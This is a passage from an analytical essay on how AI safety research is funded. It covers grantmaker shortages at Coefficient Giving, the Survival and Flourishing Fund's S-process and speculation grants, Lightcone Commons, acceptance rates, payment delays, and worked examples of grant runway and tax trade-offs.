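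The ban on other grants also has a gap. Two weeks after Apollo published it, the Frontier Model Forum announced Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped finance. A pooled fund is further removed from the companies than a direct gift, so Apollo may not count it under the ban. METR could face a similar question about the AI Security Institute, which supports METR and also runs a fund that includes money from OpenAI. There is no evidence that any of that money went to METR.

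### Work that clients will pay for

A more general objection to earned income is that clients pay for help with current problems. A business that uses AI agents to write software may buy a tool that catches the agents' mistakes, but it has little reason to pay for mathematical research on systems that don't exist yet, or for a result that its competitors could use for free. A safety group that needs customers may gradually give up the research it was founded to do.

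Apollo replies that its products address problems it expects to persist in much more capable systems. It plans to sell first to the companies that build or use the most advanced agents, and it keeps its product team separate from its researchers. That expectation is plausible for monitoring, since people will presumably still want to know what more capable agents are doing. It is less clear who would pay Apollo to study a danger that no customer has encountered yet, which is one reason it still needs philanthropy.

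Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and spends most of any profit on public research. Its clients have included the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Clients' fees can help pay for work that Epoch would otherwise have to fund through donations, even if the clients don't care about AI safety.

How much research client work can fund depends on the profit margin. In an invented example, a group has ten researchers, each costing $400,000 a year, and five of them work for clients. If clients pay 20% more than this work costs, the group earns $2.4 million on costs of $2 million. The $400,000 profit pays for one of the other five researchers, leaving the group to raise $1.6 million in grants for the remaining four. To do without grants, it would have to charge clients twice what the work costs, and probably few research groups could charge that much.

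Still, earning $2.4 million reduces the gifts this group needs from $4 million to $1.6 million, and its clients are unlikely to leave at the same time as its largest donor. But five people who could have chosen their own research now work on what clients want. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on what they would otherwise have done. If the client work is close to their own research, as a paid evaluation might be for Apollo, they lose little. A group that studies the mathematics of future systems would have to take its people off that research entirely to earn the same money.

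Government and company grant programmes can also favour immediate problems, as Canada's initial focus and the AI Safety Fund's plans for its remaining money suggest. The Alignment Project is an exception, since it supports theoretical work in economics, mathematics and other fields. OpenAI said it gave to the project partly to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. A company may therefore be willing to support long-term research through an independent fund, even if it would never buy that research for its own use.

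## Whether good projects go unfunded

Each of the explanations so far implies a different reason why a good project might not get a grant. If money is short, an assessor likes the proposal but refuses it because better ones have used up the budget. If there are too few assessors, nobody reads the proposal, or somebody reads it months too late. If there are too few independent funders, one funder's mistake or policy is enough to stop a project. The view that research relies too much on philanthropy is less about why a donor refuses than about what happens next, since a group with paying clients can survive a refusal.

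The number of refused projects therefore proves little without knowing who read them and why they said no. Funders seldom publish that.

### Five organisations and $10 million each

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser wrote that when Coefficient fails to hire a grantmaker, millions of dollars usually stay in an account for another year. Scott Alexander couldn't see why the money had to stay there. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, he named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, even by Coefficient's standards: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Palisade shows policymakers what AI systems can do in a cyberattack, and Tarbell supports journalism about AI. Alexander said he hadn't really thought the list through and meant it only as a proof of concept.

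Alexander also asked about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has sometimes hired him as an assessor. Its temporary assessors investigate for a month or two, then give millions to groups like these, on the common-sense grounds that they seem good and short of money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it does harm, the fund should stop. He couldn't see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and these five groups still lacked money.

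Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups, but the table below lists four reasons he gave why a group that Coefficient rates well might still have a funding gap. He added that sometimes a group has just won a large grant and the news hasn't spread.

These reasons fit different explanations, and fairly simple records could distinguish them.

| Why the group has a gap | What is short | What would show it |
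|---|---|---|
| It wants other funders | Independent funders | It turned down or limited an offer from Coefficient |
| Its extra work is below the bar | Money, if a richer funder would lower the bar | Coefficient investigated the extra work and refused it |
| Its need is new | Assessors | Its new plan is more recent than Coefficient's last review |
| It is in the queue | Assessors | Months passed before anyone read its request |

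Coefficient and its grantees have these records, but outsiders don't. One reader suggested that Coefficient at least tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant. This would take little effort, and the fund could then treat groups that Coefficient had reviewed and rejected differently from those it hadn't reviewed.

Public information allows a guess about each of the five. MATS got nearly $40 million from Coefficient in 2025, so another $10 million would pay for growth. Tarbell got more than $1 million from Coefficient that year. METR doesn't list Coefficient among its supporters, so it depends on other donors, whose money Muehlhauser considers scarcer. Apollo had just turned down some of the money investors offered it, which suggests it wasn't short of money. Palisade is probably Alexander's best example, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's assessors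 thought it could use more than the fund was giving.

However, all five are well known, and the projects most likely to go unread are ones that Alexander couldn't have named. He said in September that billionaires had covered most of the obvious things, but less obvious projects could still be short of funding.

### Quick and careful assessment

Muehlhauser also answered the question about the Survival and Flourishing Fund, saying he didn't know many of its latest grantees. He said Coefficient was happy to fund many of the others generously, but he had information that made him doubtful about some, and he wondered whether assessors with more time would have made the same choice.

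This suggests that quick assessment may work well on average and still fund some projects that a careful assessor would refuse, a possibility Alexander left out. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the funder is short of time or money. Suppose a quick assessment takes 10 hours and 70% of the projects it approves turn out well, while a careful one takes 60 hours and 85% turn out well. Every grant is $200,000, and a grantmaker has 1,500 hours for approved projects. With unlimited money, quick assessment leads to 150 grants and 105 good projects, while careful assessment leads to 25 grants and about 21 good projects. With only $5 million to give, both methods lead to 25 grants, but the quick one funds only 17 or 18 good projects, compared with about 21 for the careful one.

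On these invented figures, a funder with plenty of money and few staff should be quick, and one with little money should be careful. In May the richer funder seems to have been more careful. The argument for speed is weaker where a bad grant can do harm as well as waste money, and Coefficient also has more of a reputation to lose. Still, Coefficient has since shortened its investigations, so it is now closer to Alexander's position than it was when it answered him.

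### Why a rich funder has a bar

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in a year, so it can afford $300,000 for a good small project. If it rejects one to prioritize its most important bets, it must expect the money or staff time to do more good elsewhere or later.

Coefficient's own forecasts weaken the case for waiting. It expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be ready for them. It also thinks money is worth more to an organisation today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. If money will be more plentiful later, the last dollar given in 2028 will go to a weaker project than the last dollar given now. A funder that believes this should accept projects today that it would have refused in 2024, and Coefficient's rapid growth suggests that it sometimes does. Where it still refuses good projects, a shortage of staff time is a more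 likely reason than a shortage of money.

Julian Hazell had seen the governance team reject good proposals for lack of time. He also said that even when a grantmaker had time and liked a project, they had to persuade a senior colleague who knew much less about the area to approve it. Hazell thought outsiders overestimated how obvious the best grants were.

Some refusals have little to do with money, time or quality. Aaron Scher argued in a comment on Muehlhauser's post that if money and strong applicants were both plentiful, the existing grantmakers could set a lowish bar. Another reader replied that grants must meet other conditions too. The original donor may limit spending on overheads, the work may fall outside the funder's charitable purpose, or it may put the funder's reputation at risk.

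### Whether Coefficient's extra grants were as good

If good projects were going unfunded in 2024 because nobody had time to assess them, a funder that hired more assessors should have been able to give much more without lowering its standards. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel wrote that Coefficient's technical team had tripled its staff in a year and raised its grants from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. The final figures were $46 million and $157 million, a similar rate of growth.

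Mendel uses "distribution" to mean more than the average. He says the team gave about three times as much both to the very best projects and to ordinary ones. If the team had only moved further down a ranked list, it would have funded the best projects in the first year and weaker ones in the second.

The team judged this for itself, and Mendel doesn't describe how. He wrote before the end of 2025, too early for most of that year's grants to have produced many results, so he was presumably comparing what the team expected from each year's grants. The team had also chosen those grants. Mendel was recruiting too, and worse additional grants would have made the job sound less attractive.

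A judgement like this could easily miss a moderate decline. Suppose the first $46 million produces two units of good per dollar and the additional $111 million produces 1.6. The average for all $157 million is then 1.72, which is 14% lower, and nobody could detect that in research grants a few months old. If the additional money produced only one unit per dollar, the average would fall by 35%, which experienced grantmakers might notice. Mendel's claim is therefore decent evidence that the extra grants weren't much worse, but poor evidence that they were equally good.

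A colleague on the team gave a reason to believe him. Mendel knew more than this colleague about theory and interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, so he could assess proposals in these areas faster, defend them more confidently and suggest improvements. Without him, the colleague thought, the team would have made fewer and worse grants there. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size. If so, a new specialist can start with the best projects in an area that nobody was covering, rather than continue down the team's existing list.

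This supports the view that there were too few assessors, but not all the projects were already awaiting assessment in 2024. Mendel spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for them, pitching ideas to researchers and steering applicants towards bigger plans. Some of the extra money must have gone to projects that nobody would otherwise have proposed.

Staff and money also rose together in 2025, so we can't tell from the claim which of them had been holding the team back. The year 2026 would be a better test because Coefficient's giving has grown much faster than its staff. If the quality of its grants has held up again, a shortage of assessors was less of a constraint than Coefficient thought, while a fall in quality may mean that it did need more of them.

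### Projects that one funder can't or won't recognise

The team can't judge what it misses as easily as it can judge the quality of the projects it funds. One critic, who had had three calls with Coefficient, commented on Mendel's post that the organisation could fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding. The critic partly exempted Mendel.

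The critic blamed this partly on the conversations grantmakers have. Most people who talk to them want money for something specific, so grantmakers can't treat what they hear as neutral advice. Many of the people who understand the hardest problems are also bad at describing the mainstream, experimental approach in terms its supporters would accept. A grantmaker who favours that approach is likely to find them frustrating and discount their views. If the critic is right, one grantmaker who deeply understood work on these problems would help it more than several who didn't, and the team could keep reporting constant quality while missing the same projects every year.

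Coefficient could reasonably answer that rejected applicants often think the assessor didn't understand them. An outsider can't tell whether an applicant is right unless a second funder with different expertise pays for the rejected work.

A second funder is also the only solution when the first one has a conflict of interest. When Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, another critic wrote that a conflict of interest kept it from funding the Alignment Research Center, a well-known theoretical group. Such conflicts are common in a small field where many grantmakers and researchers have lived or worked together, and a funder can't always remove them by hiring more staff or increasing its budget. Coefficient itself estimates that outside donors can find much better marginal grants than Good Ventures can, which suggests that exclusions of some kind matter.

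### Acceptance rates and near misses

Alexander himself runs a grant programme, which covers AI and many other fields. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme funded 42 of 654 applications. It also reports that the assessors turned down some great ideas because they couldn't investigate deeply enough to feel comfortable, had complicated conflicts of interest, or didn't have enough money. Other good ideas didn't suit the programme's approach. It doesn't report how often each reason applied. But Alexander had already turned down good applicants because he couldn't assess them properly when he asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient couldn't just hand out the money.

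The Alignment Project, which UK AISI leads, received applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The table shows its acceptance rate alongside those of Alexander's programme and the AI companies' joint fund.

| Programme | Applications | Grants | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants 2025, all fields | 654 | 42 | 6.4% |
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800 | 60 | About 7.5% |
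| Alignment Project, shortlisted proposals only | 101 | 60 | 59% |
| AI Safety Fund, second round | No figure | 11 | About 10% |

Low acceptance rates like these don't show that good projects went unfunded. Short application forms and well-known funders attract more hopeless applications. Someone who applies to five funders and gets one grant also adds four rejections to the statistics, even though the project was funded.

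The 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted but then refused are more informative. If each applicant asked for the average grant, about £450,000, funding them all would have cost about £18 million, or roughly 2.4% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year. Coefficient might not want to fund most of them. But people with technical knowledge had already reviewed them twice, so another funder could assess them with less work than 41 new proposals. Some of the applicants may have found money elsewhere since then.

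In 2025 twelve assessors, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund calls recommenders, advised on how to divide Jaan Tallinn's money. The fund then published the further grants they would have recommended with a larger budget, so that other donors could make them.

Suppose an assessor thinks the first $200,000 for a group is worth three units per dollar and the next $300,000 is worth 1.5. If the most valuable grants are funded first and the budget runs out at two units per dollar, the group gets $200,000 and the other $300,000 goes unfunded. The assessor has already reviewed the group and wants to give it more, so the gap comes from a lack of money rather than a review backlog or a low opinion of the work.

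This is the clearest evidence that money can be short, but the assessors didn't know what Coefficient or anyone else would later give the same groups. The shortage may also be temporary, because the budget isn't fixed. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10–20 million through its main track and smaller amounts through two specialised ones. It recommended $63 million across the whole round, far more than planned, so some groups that would otherwise have narrowly missed out presumably got grants.

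Some projects may also never have reached the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders in 2025. Applicants first asked for a "speculation grant", a form of early funding, and the fund guaranteed a place in the main assessment only to those whose requests it approved. Any project the recommenders didn't see wouldn't appear among the near misses.

The Long-Term Future Fund seems to have lacked people to run it more than money. When it closed, it still had at least $3.7 million to pass on, enough for three years of grants at its 2025 rate. Unless most of that money arrived very late, the fund could have paid for more projects in its last year and a half than it did.

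On Manifund, no donor or regrantor has to read a proposal, so it can go unfunded without anyone rejecting it. An applicant who gets no money therefore doesn't know whether people read the proposal and disliked it or nobody read it.

The balance between money and projects can also change quickly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, written in 2023, reported that grantmakers had complained for years of having too few promising people and projects to fund, but within a month or two were complaining of too little money instead. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, but it included a round of Oliver Habryka's programme, Lightspeed Grants, which had received far more applications than it could fund. Views of the shortage formed then, or even in 2024, may not hold in a year when Coefficient's budget has nearly tripled.

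### Public appeals

A missed public fundraising target may be a sign that money is short, but its meaning depends on how the organisation set the target. The sum may be what the organisation needs to survive or what it wants in order to grow (Balsa gave a figure for each), and a cautious group may ask only for what it expects to get.

Matching pledges make appeals even harder to interpret. In late 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute up to $1.3 million, and to Palisade up to $900,000. One donor at first took such pledges as a sign of which groups the fund most wanted others to support, but someone who worked for a recipient corrected him. Applicants can choose to take part of their grant as a pledge, and the fund's algorithm then favours them somewhat because each of the fund's dollars also brings in outside money.

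A matching pledge increases the loss from a disappointing appeal. If the pledge to the institute matches each dollar from the public, up to $1.3 million, the institute can receive $2.6 million in total. If the public gives only $800,000, the institute receives $1.6 million, so a $500,000 shortfall in public donations costs it $1 million.

Michael Dickens, who had written a report on AI safety for Rethink Priorities, was deciding where to give $40,000. He couldn't find a grantmaker he trusted enough to follow, so he reviewed the organisations himself. He emailed Palisade about its finances but got no reply, so he relied partly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list to judge whether Palisade could use more money. He chose PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress. Few donors would do this much work for a gift of that size, so small groups may miss out on money from donors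 who would like their projects.

### Research charities and political advocacy

In spring 2026 a donor adviser argued that research charities had plenty of money but political advocacy had far too little. She urged donors to switch their giving from 501(c)(3) organisations to 501(c)(4)s, which can lobby freely, even though donors would lose the tax deduction.

She pointed out that FAR.AI had raised more than $30 million and MATS had received nearly $40 million from Coefficient. Meanwhile, the largest AI safety 501(c)(4) had spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, compared with more than $100 million from the AI industry. She also counted 158 grants in Coefficient's main AI fund for 2025 and found only three for policy work.

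The count of three was wrong. A reader listed several other policy grants of over $1 million each, including ones to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, and the adviser admitted that she had searched the list for the word "policy". But these groups were all 501(c)(3)s, so the correction didn't affect her point about lobbying organisations. She had found one large grant to a lobbying organisation, $3 million for Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2024.

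Her main comparison is also uneven. Most of FAR.AI's money came from a three-year grant worth less than $10 million a year. The $310,000 is one year's spending on lobbying alone, and an advocacy group also pays for public campaigns and other staff. One of the 501(c)(4)s she recommended had started with $20 million from Anthropic. Advocates may still have far less than the industry they want to regulate, but the gap between advocacy and research is smaller than her figures suggest.

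The tax difference is easier to calculate. A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a 501(c)(3) gets no deduction on the first $25,000, which is 0.5% of income. The other $975,000 reduces federal tax by 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. For the same cost, the donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4), where gifts aren't deductible. The 501(c)(4) would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar to match the larger gift. For someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000, the whole gift falls within the first 0.5%, so the deduction makes no difference. Gifts of shares and state taxes change these results.

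Dickens agreed that advocacy was short of money but thought the adviser was wrong about which groups lacked it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade and PauseAI US are all 501(c)(3)s that do advocacy, and he said all but perhaps the first were short of money. In his view this was because most big funders disliked advocacy about the risk of human extinction, with exceptions such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If tax status were the main cause, these three should have been much better funded than the lobbying groups.

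The adviser accepted that the distinction between research and advocacy mattered more than tax status. She still found tax status a useful guide, because most private foundations, donor-advised funds and company matching schemes can't or don't give to 501(c)(4)s. Dickens agreed that this put 501(c)(4)s at a disadvantage but didn't think it explained much of the shortage. He gave no budgets to back up his list, and he had supported PauseAI US himself. But his view fits Good Ventures' decision in 2024 to stop funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is a 501(c)(3).

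Neither the adviser nor Dickens showed that small research groups have enough money. The adviser's examples, FAR.AI and MATS, are among the largest organisations in the field, and three researchers looking for their first $200,000 don't benefit from FAR.AI's grant unless FAR.AI hires them. Donors also can't tell from total research funding what the next dollar would do at a particular group. Dickens limited his claim about advocacy to the present and wasn't sure it would still be true a year later.

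## Why large grants take months

A group may wait months for its money even when the funder likes its work. Examining the proposal takes little of that time. If a grantmaker needs 100 hours to investigate a $10 million grant, one person working on it full time could finish in two and a half weeks. The group spends the rest of the time waiting for the grantmaker to get to the proposal, a funding round to close, a colleague to read the case, or lawyers and banks to finish their checks.

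### From proposal to payment

A large grant usually starts with a conversation or a short proposal, then goes through the steps below. The order varies, and funders publish times for only some of the steps.

| Step | What it guards against | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Short proposal | Weeks of work on a hopeless application | Up to 3 weeks in Coefficient's governance call |
| Full proposal | A plan too vague to judge | Up to 3 more weeks in the same call |
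| Investigation and references | A weak team or an unworkable plan | No figure |
| Budget review | Waste, or paying for something another funder has covered | No figure |
| Approval | One grantmaker's mistakes or favouritism | No figure |
| Legal checks | Fraud and unlawful payments | 1–3 months for companies (Survival and Flourishing Fund) |
| Agreement and transfer | Disputes about what the money is for | About 20 working days for charities, sometimes 1–3 months more (Survival and Flourishing Fund) |

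Funders check references because a good proposal is weak evidence that its author can run a team. They also review the budget, which can lead to a larger grant if the applicants have asked for too little to hire the people their plan needs.

Payment doesn't always follow quickly after approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund only recommends grants, and a separate body does its own checks before paying them. The extra one to three months in the table are for checks by a donor-advised fund. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned that some recommended grants might never go through if they proved too difficult or slow to arrange. The terms can also take time to consider. By default, recipients must openly license any intellectual property they create, though the fund makes exceptions where openness could defeat the purpose, as with hardware designed to reveal tampering.

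A recipient's location can also be an obstacle. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, finds it almost impossible to send grants to India or Russia. A reader in India, commenting on Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), suggested that the platform buy research as a service instead, because Indian law treats such payments differently from foreign donations. Habryka said he would look into it.

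Even a final recommendation may bring no new cash at first. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $276,000 for Timaeus, but $70,000 of this was an earlier quick grant, and the other $206,000 was a matching pledge that depended on outside donations. Matching pledges made up 28% of the money recommended in that round, and recipients couldn't safely count them as runway.

### How the S-process divides the money

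The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants through its S-process, in which the "S" stands for "simulation". According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, assessors and donors work in a shared app over a series of meetings, and the donors have the final say. Each assessor estimates how much good the next dollar would do at each applicant, given what that applicant has already received. The assessors then take turns giving to the applicant where they think the next dollar would do the most good.

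In this invented example, Ana and Ben each have $200,000 to direct, in steps of $100,000. The last two columns show how much good each thinks a dollar would do.

| Applicant | Portion of funding | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | First $100,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Group A | Second $100,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Group B | First $100,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Group B | Second $100,000 | 2 | 0 |
| Group C | First $100,000 | 1 | 4 |
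| Group C | Second $100,000 | 0 | 2 |

Ana starts by giving $100,000 to Group A, and Ben gives $100,000 to Group C. Ana values another $100,000 for Group A at only 3 per dollar, so she gives the rest of her money to Group B. Ben would have paid for Group A's first $100,000, but Ana already has, so he gives his remaining money to Group C. Groups A and B get $100,000 each, and Group C gets $200,000.

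If the two had averaged their scores and spent the $400,000 from the highest score down, Group A would have got $200,000 and Group C only $100,000. The S-process therefore lets an enthusiastic assessor support a group that others don't value. In 2025 the three assessors on a panel concerned with AI and freedom recommended $1.56 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while the six on the main panel recommended $46,000. The fund also directs some money, about a tenth of the total in 2025, by the average of all the assessors' scores.

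Ana could do better by hiding her interest in Group A. Ben would then fund Group A on his second turn, and she could give all her money to Group B. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, says people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious.

Jaan Tallinn similarly decides how much to trust each assessor by stating how much he values each additional dollar that goes through them. The assessors discuss the applications and revise their scores until the last meeting. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its account of a 2023 round that the assessors vote on which topics to discuss first.

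The app can do the arithmetic quickly, so most of the time goes on reading and meetings. In 2026 each assessor had over 200 applications to consider and was supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round, or less than nine minutes per application. If all twelve had kept to their hours, each application would have received less than two hours of attention in total, in a process that takes most of a year. Zvi Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours and still felt short of time. He complained that the procedure made assessors return to every application several times and said it was "under a lot of strain".

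### Rounds and deadlines

The table shows the planned dates for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (from *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*) and for the first two rounds of Lightcone Commons. A technical AI safety group would normally enter the fund's main round.

| Round | Deadline | Recommendations | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main round | 22 April 2026 | September | By the end of 2026 |
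| Climate change | 10 June | By the end of November | By the end of March 2027 |
| Animal welfare | 24 June | By the end of November | By the end of March 2027 |
| Human self-enhancement | 8 July | By the end of November | By the end of March 2027 |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 23 August | About 23 October | Usually within a month |
| Lightcone Commons, second round | About 23 November | About 23 January 2027 | Usually within a month |

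A group that applied to the main round on the last day would wait about five months for an answer and could wait more than eight for the money. The fund used to be faster. Applications for its second round of 2021 closed on 23 August, and the fund planned to pay at the end of November, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021).

Missing a deadline also means a longer wait than it used to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page lists two general rounds a year from 2020 to 2023, but one in 2024. If the fund keeps the same calendar in 2027, a group that missed the April 2026 deadline by a day would wait about 17 months for a recommendation. With one round a year, a group that needs money at a random time waits six months on average for the next deadline, then another five for an answer.

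Lightcone Commons plans four rounds a year, which reduces the average wait for a deadline to six weeks. Habryka has also cut much of the work. The application has four required sections, and the platform imports recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Staff read and rate each application first. Assessors can then skip those outside their field, and they don't have to attend meetings. An assessor still needs 20 to 30 hours for each round, after 40 to 50 hours of preparation, but earns a 2% fee, which is $40,000 for directing $2 million in a round.

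Several donors can support the same group without negotiating over each grant, because they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. In Habryka's example, one donor has a budget of $3 million and wants to give a project up to $100,000, while a second has $1 million and wants to give it up to $150,000. The first donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second donor also pays the remaining $50,000, so each pays $75,000 in total. Donors can change their choices until everyone approves the final list, then have two months to pay. Habryka says he will permanently exclude any donor who doesn't pay in time.

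One reader objected that applicants would still wait two to five months for a decision, longer than with other major funders. Habryka replied that only the first round needed an early deadline, and that the average wait would be closer to two months after that. But by his timetable, a group that applied on 24 August would get an answer around 23 January, five months later. For the wait to average two months with quarterly rounds, the platform would have to accept applications until about two weeks before it announced its recommendations. Habryka hopes to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027, which he thinks would cut the average wait to two or three weeks.

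Part of the time Lightcone Commons saves may come from giving unfamiliar applicants less attention. As Habryka understands the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rules, at least one assessor has to investigate each application in a round. On Lightcone Commons, if no assessor finds an applicant interesting, the application may get no attention after the staff's first reading.

### Queues and runway

A funder without fixed rounds can still keep applicants waiting. If 60 proposals are in the queue and the funder decides on 15 a month, the average wait is four months, provided that new proposals arrive at the same rate. If 20 arrive each month instead, the queue grows to 120 after a year, and a new applicant faces an eight-month wait even though the funder is working as fast as before. Coefficient's technical team made about 17 grants a month in 2025, so the example is realistic in scale.

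Small changes in speed can also have large effects. If the funder in this example shortened its investigations by a quarter, it could decide 20 proposals a month. With 15 arriving each month, it would clear the backlog in a year.

Suppose a small group has $900,000 and spends $150,000 a month, so its money will last six months. It applies today to a funder that takes four months to decide and one more to pay. The group has to give its staff two months' notice before it stops paying them.

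| Months from now | Cash left | Decision on time | Decision a month late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $900,000 | Group applies | Group applies |
| 4 | $300,000 | Answer arrives, on the last day to give notice | Last day to give notice, with no answer |
| 5 | $150,000 | Grant arrives | Answer arrives |
| 6 | Nothing, without the grant | Work continues | Grant arrives as the last cash runs out |

If the decision is a month late, the group has to give notice before it knows the answer. It may then dismiss people unnecessarily, because the money would still arrive just in time to pay everyone. If the group instead waits to give notice and the answer in month five is no, it will have $150,000 left and owe its staff two more months' pay. Those two months would cost $300,000 if its other spending continued, so waiting puts the staff's wages at risk.

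To cover a one-month delay, the group should apply with seven months of cash, or $1.05 million. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, it would have needed about $1.25 million in April just to last until the latest planned payment date. Few new groups have that much in reserve.

### Coefficient's faster decisions

In spring 2026, two senior staff at Coefficient Giving, George Rosenfeld and Ryan Fugate, led a project to speed up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient also shortened its investigations and cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. It approved a grant to the mathematician and Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The $10 million grant is for starting an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to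 work on AI safety.

Resolution's $160 million grant took six weeks, so a large grant doesn't have to take months. Resolution's leaders were already well known in the field. Tsimerman's achievements also made part of the investigation easy, because they had already shown that he was good at mathematics. The 12 days covered only the approval, and Coefficient still had to arrange payment.

Removing an approver lets more bad grants through. Suppose grantmakers recommend 100 grants, ten of them bad, and each review by a colleague takes two weeks. The first colleague stops five of the bad grants, and a second would stop two or three of the rest. Without the second review, the funder makes two or three more bad grants, but about 90 good applicants hear back two weeks sooner. This is probably worthwhile unless a bad grant could do serious harm.

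Coefficient Giving says the new system leaves more decisions to the staff who know the most about a grant, which partly answers Julian Hazell's complaint about senior approvers. An unfamiliar group might benefit from having fewer people to persuade. Shorter investigations should also help everyone in the queue.

But new groups will probably gain less than established ones, which grantmakers can more easily recognise as clearly above the bar. Giving established groups priority can also make others wait longer. Suppose 60 proposals from unfamiliar groups are in the queue, and the funder goes from deciding 15 proposals a month to 20. If it takes them in order, the last group waits three months instead of four. If ten well-known grantees a month go to the front, the funder decides only ten of the queued proposals a month, and the last group waits six months.

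Coefficient could settle the question by publishing separate average waits for first-time applicants and renewals. Its announcement gave examples but no averages. Averages would exclude small groups that could not apply because Coefficient had closed the relevant call for proposals.

### Quick grants and bridge funding

A small group can sometimes get an answer within days from BlueDot or from a Manifund regrantor, who can decide alone. The hard part is finding a regrantor who is interested and has enough money left.

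Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are another quick route. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 people, called speculators, who together had about $20 million to give in early 2025. A speculator can approve a grant a week after the application, though there is no fixed time limit. Most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month, and most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

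The fund subtracts a speculation grant from what it later recommends. If a group gets $100,000 early and the assessors later recommend $400,000, it receives another $300,000. If they recommend only $60,000, it gets nothing more but keeps the $100,000.

Lightcone Commons has a similar system of "direct grants". If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project refills the grantor's budget. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round, but in later rounds he wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within two weeks. He had tried to build a fast funder before. In June 2023, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) offered answers within 14 days to applicants who chose a special track and within 30 to 60 days to everyone else. That programme planned to give $5 million and recommended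 $9.62 million.

Either system can provide a bridge grant, which keeps a group going while it waits for a larger decision. If the group in the runway example gets $300,000 in its third month, it can last eight months instead of six. It doesn't have to give notice until month six, so an answer in month five comes in time. If the same funder makes both grants and deducts the first from the second, the bridge costs nothing extra when the answer is yes. With a 75% chance of a yes, the expected extra cost is a quarter of $300,000, or $75,000.

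Most speculation grants are too small to work this way for an established team. Nearly three-quarters of those on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for 2025 were $100,000 or less, and $100,000 would keep the example group going for about three weeks. The typical speculator has a budget of $400,000, so a $300,000 bridge would use most of it. Some speculators also wait until after the round's deadline to see who else has applied, which is too late for anyone whose money runs out first. Speculation grants suit one or two people better. The same list includes, for example, a $200,000 grant to the researcher John Wentworth.

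### Whether quick grants are worse

Speculators have a reason to choose carefully, because after each round the fund increases or reduces their budgets according to how highly the assessors value their grants. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's example, Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute, which leaves her $150,000. The assessors think well of the grant and Tallinn is generous that year, so her budget grows by $99,000 and she has $249,000 for the next round. If the assessors had thought the grant worthless, she would have had $150,000.

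This rewards speculators for predicting what the assessors will like. It discourages carelessness, but it also discourages funding unusual projects that the assessors may not understand. Alice can still fund such a project if she accepts a smaller budget later.

Speculation grants, which are decided quickly, sometimes exceed the total that the assessors later recommend for the same group, and the size of this excess gives a rough check on the quick decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports excesses totaling $0.85 million that year, or about 18% of the speculation money already paid to recommended groups. In 2025 they totaled $0.59 million, or about 9%.

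The true shares are probably higher. In both years, the groups on the published list account for the whole excess, so the totals seem to leave out applicants who got a speculation grant and then no recommendation. If 60 such applicants got $20,000 each in 2025, they would add $1.2 million, twice the published excess. Small grants like these may also have been worthwhile just for getting applicants into the round.

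Some of the excess reflects disagreement more than haste. Over half of the 2024 figure came from one university laboratory in Australia, which got $480,000 from speculators when the assessors recommended $32,000. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute got $260,000 from speculators in 2024, against a recommendation of $53,000, and another $235,000 the next year, against a recommendation of $85,000. The speculators could have known about the first result by then, so they may have valued the institute's work more than the assessors did, and nobody has yet shown which of them was right.

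A funder that is unsure about a new group can pay part of the money early and continue investigating. Three months' costs for the example group would be $450,000. If the investigation goes badly, the funder has lost that much instead of a full year's $1.8 million, and the group still has time to give its staff proper notice.

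## How uncertain funding changes research plans

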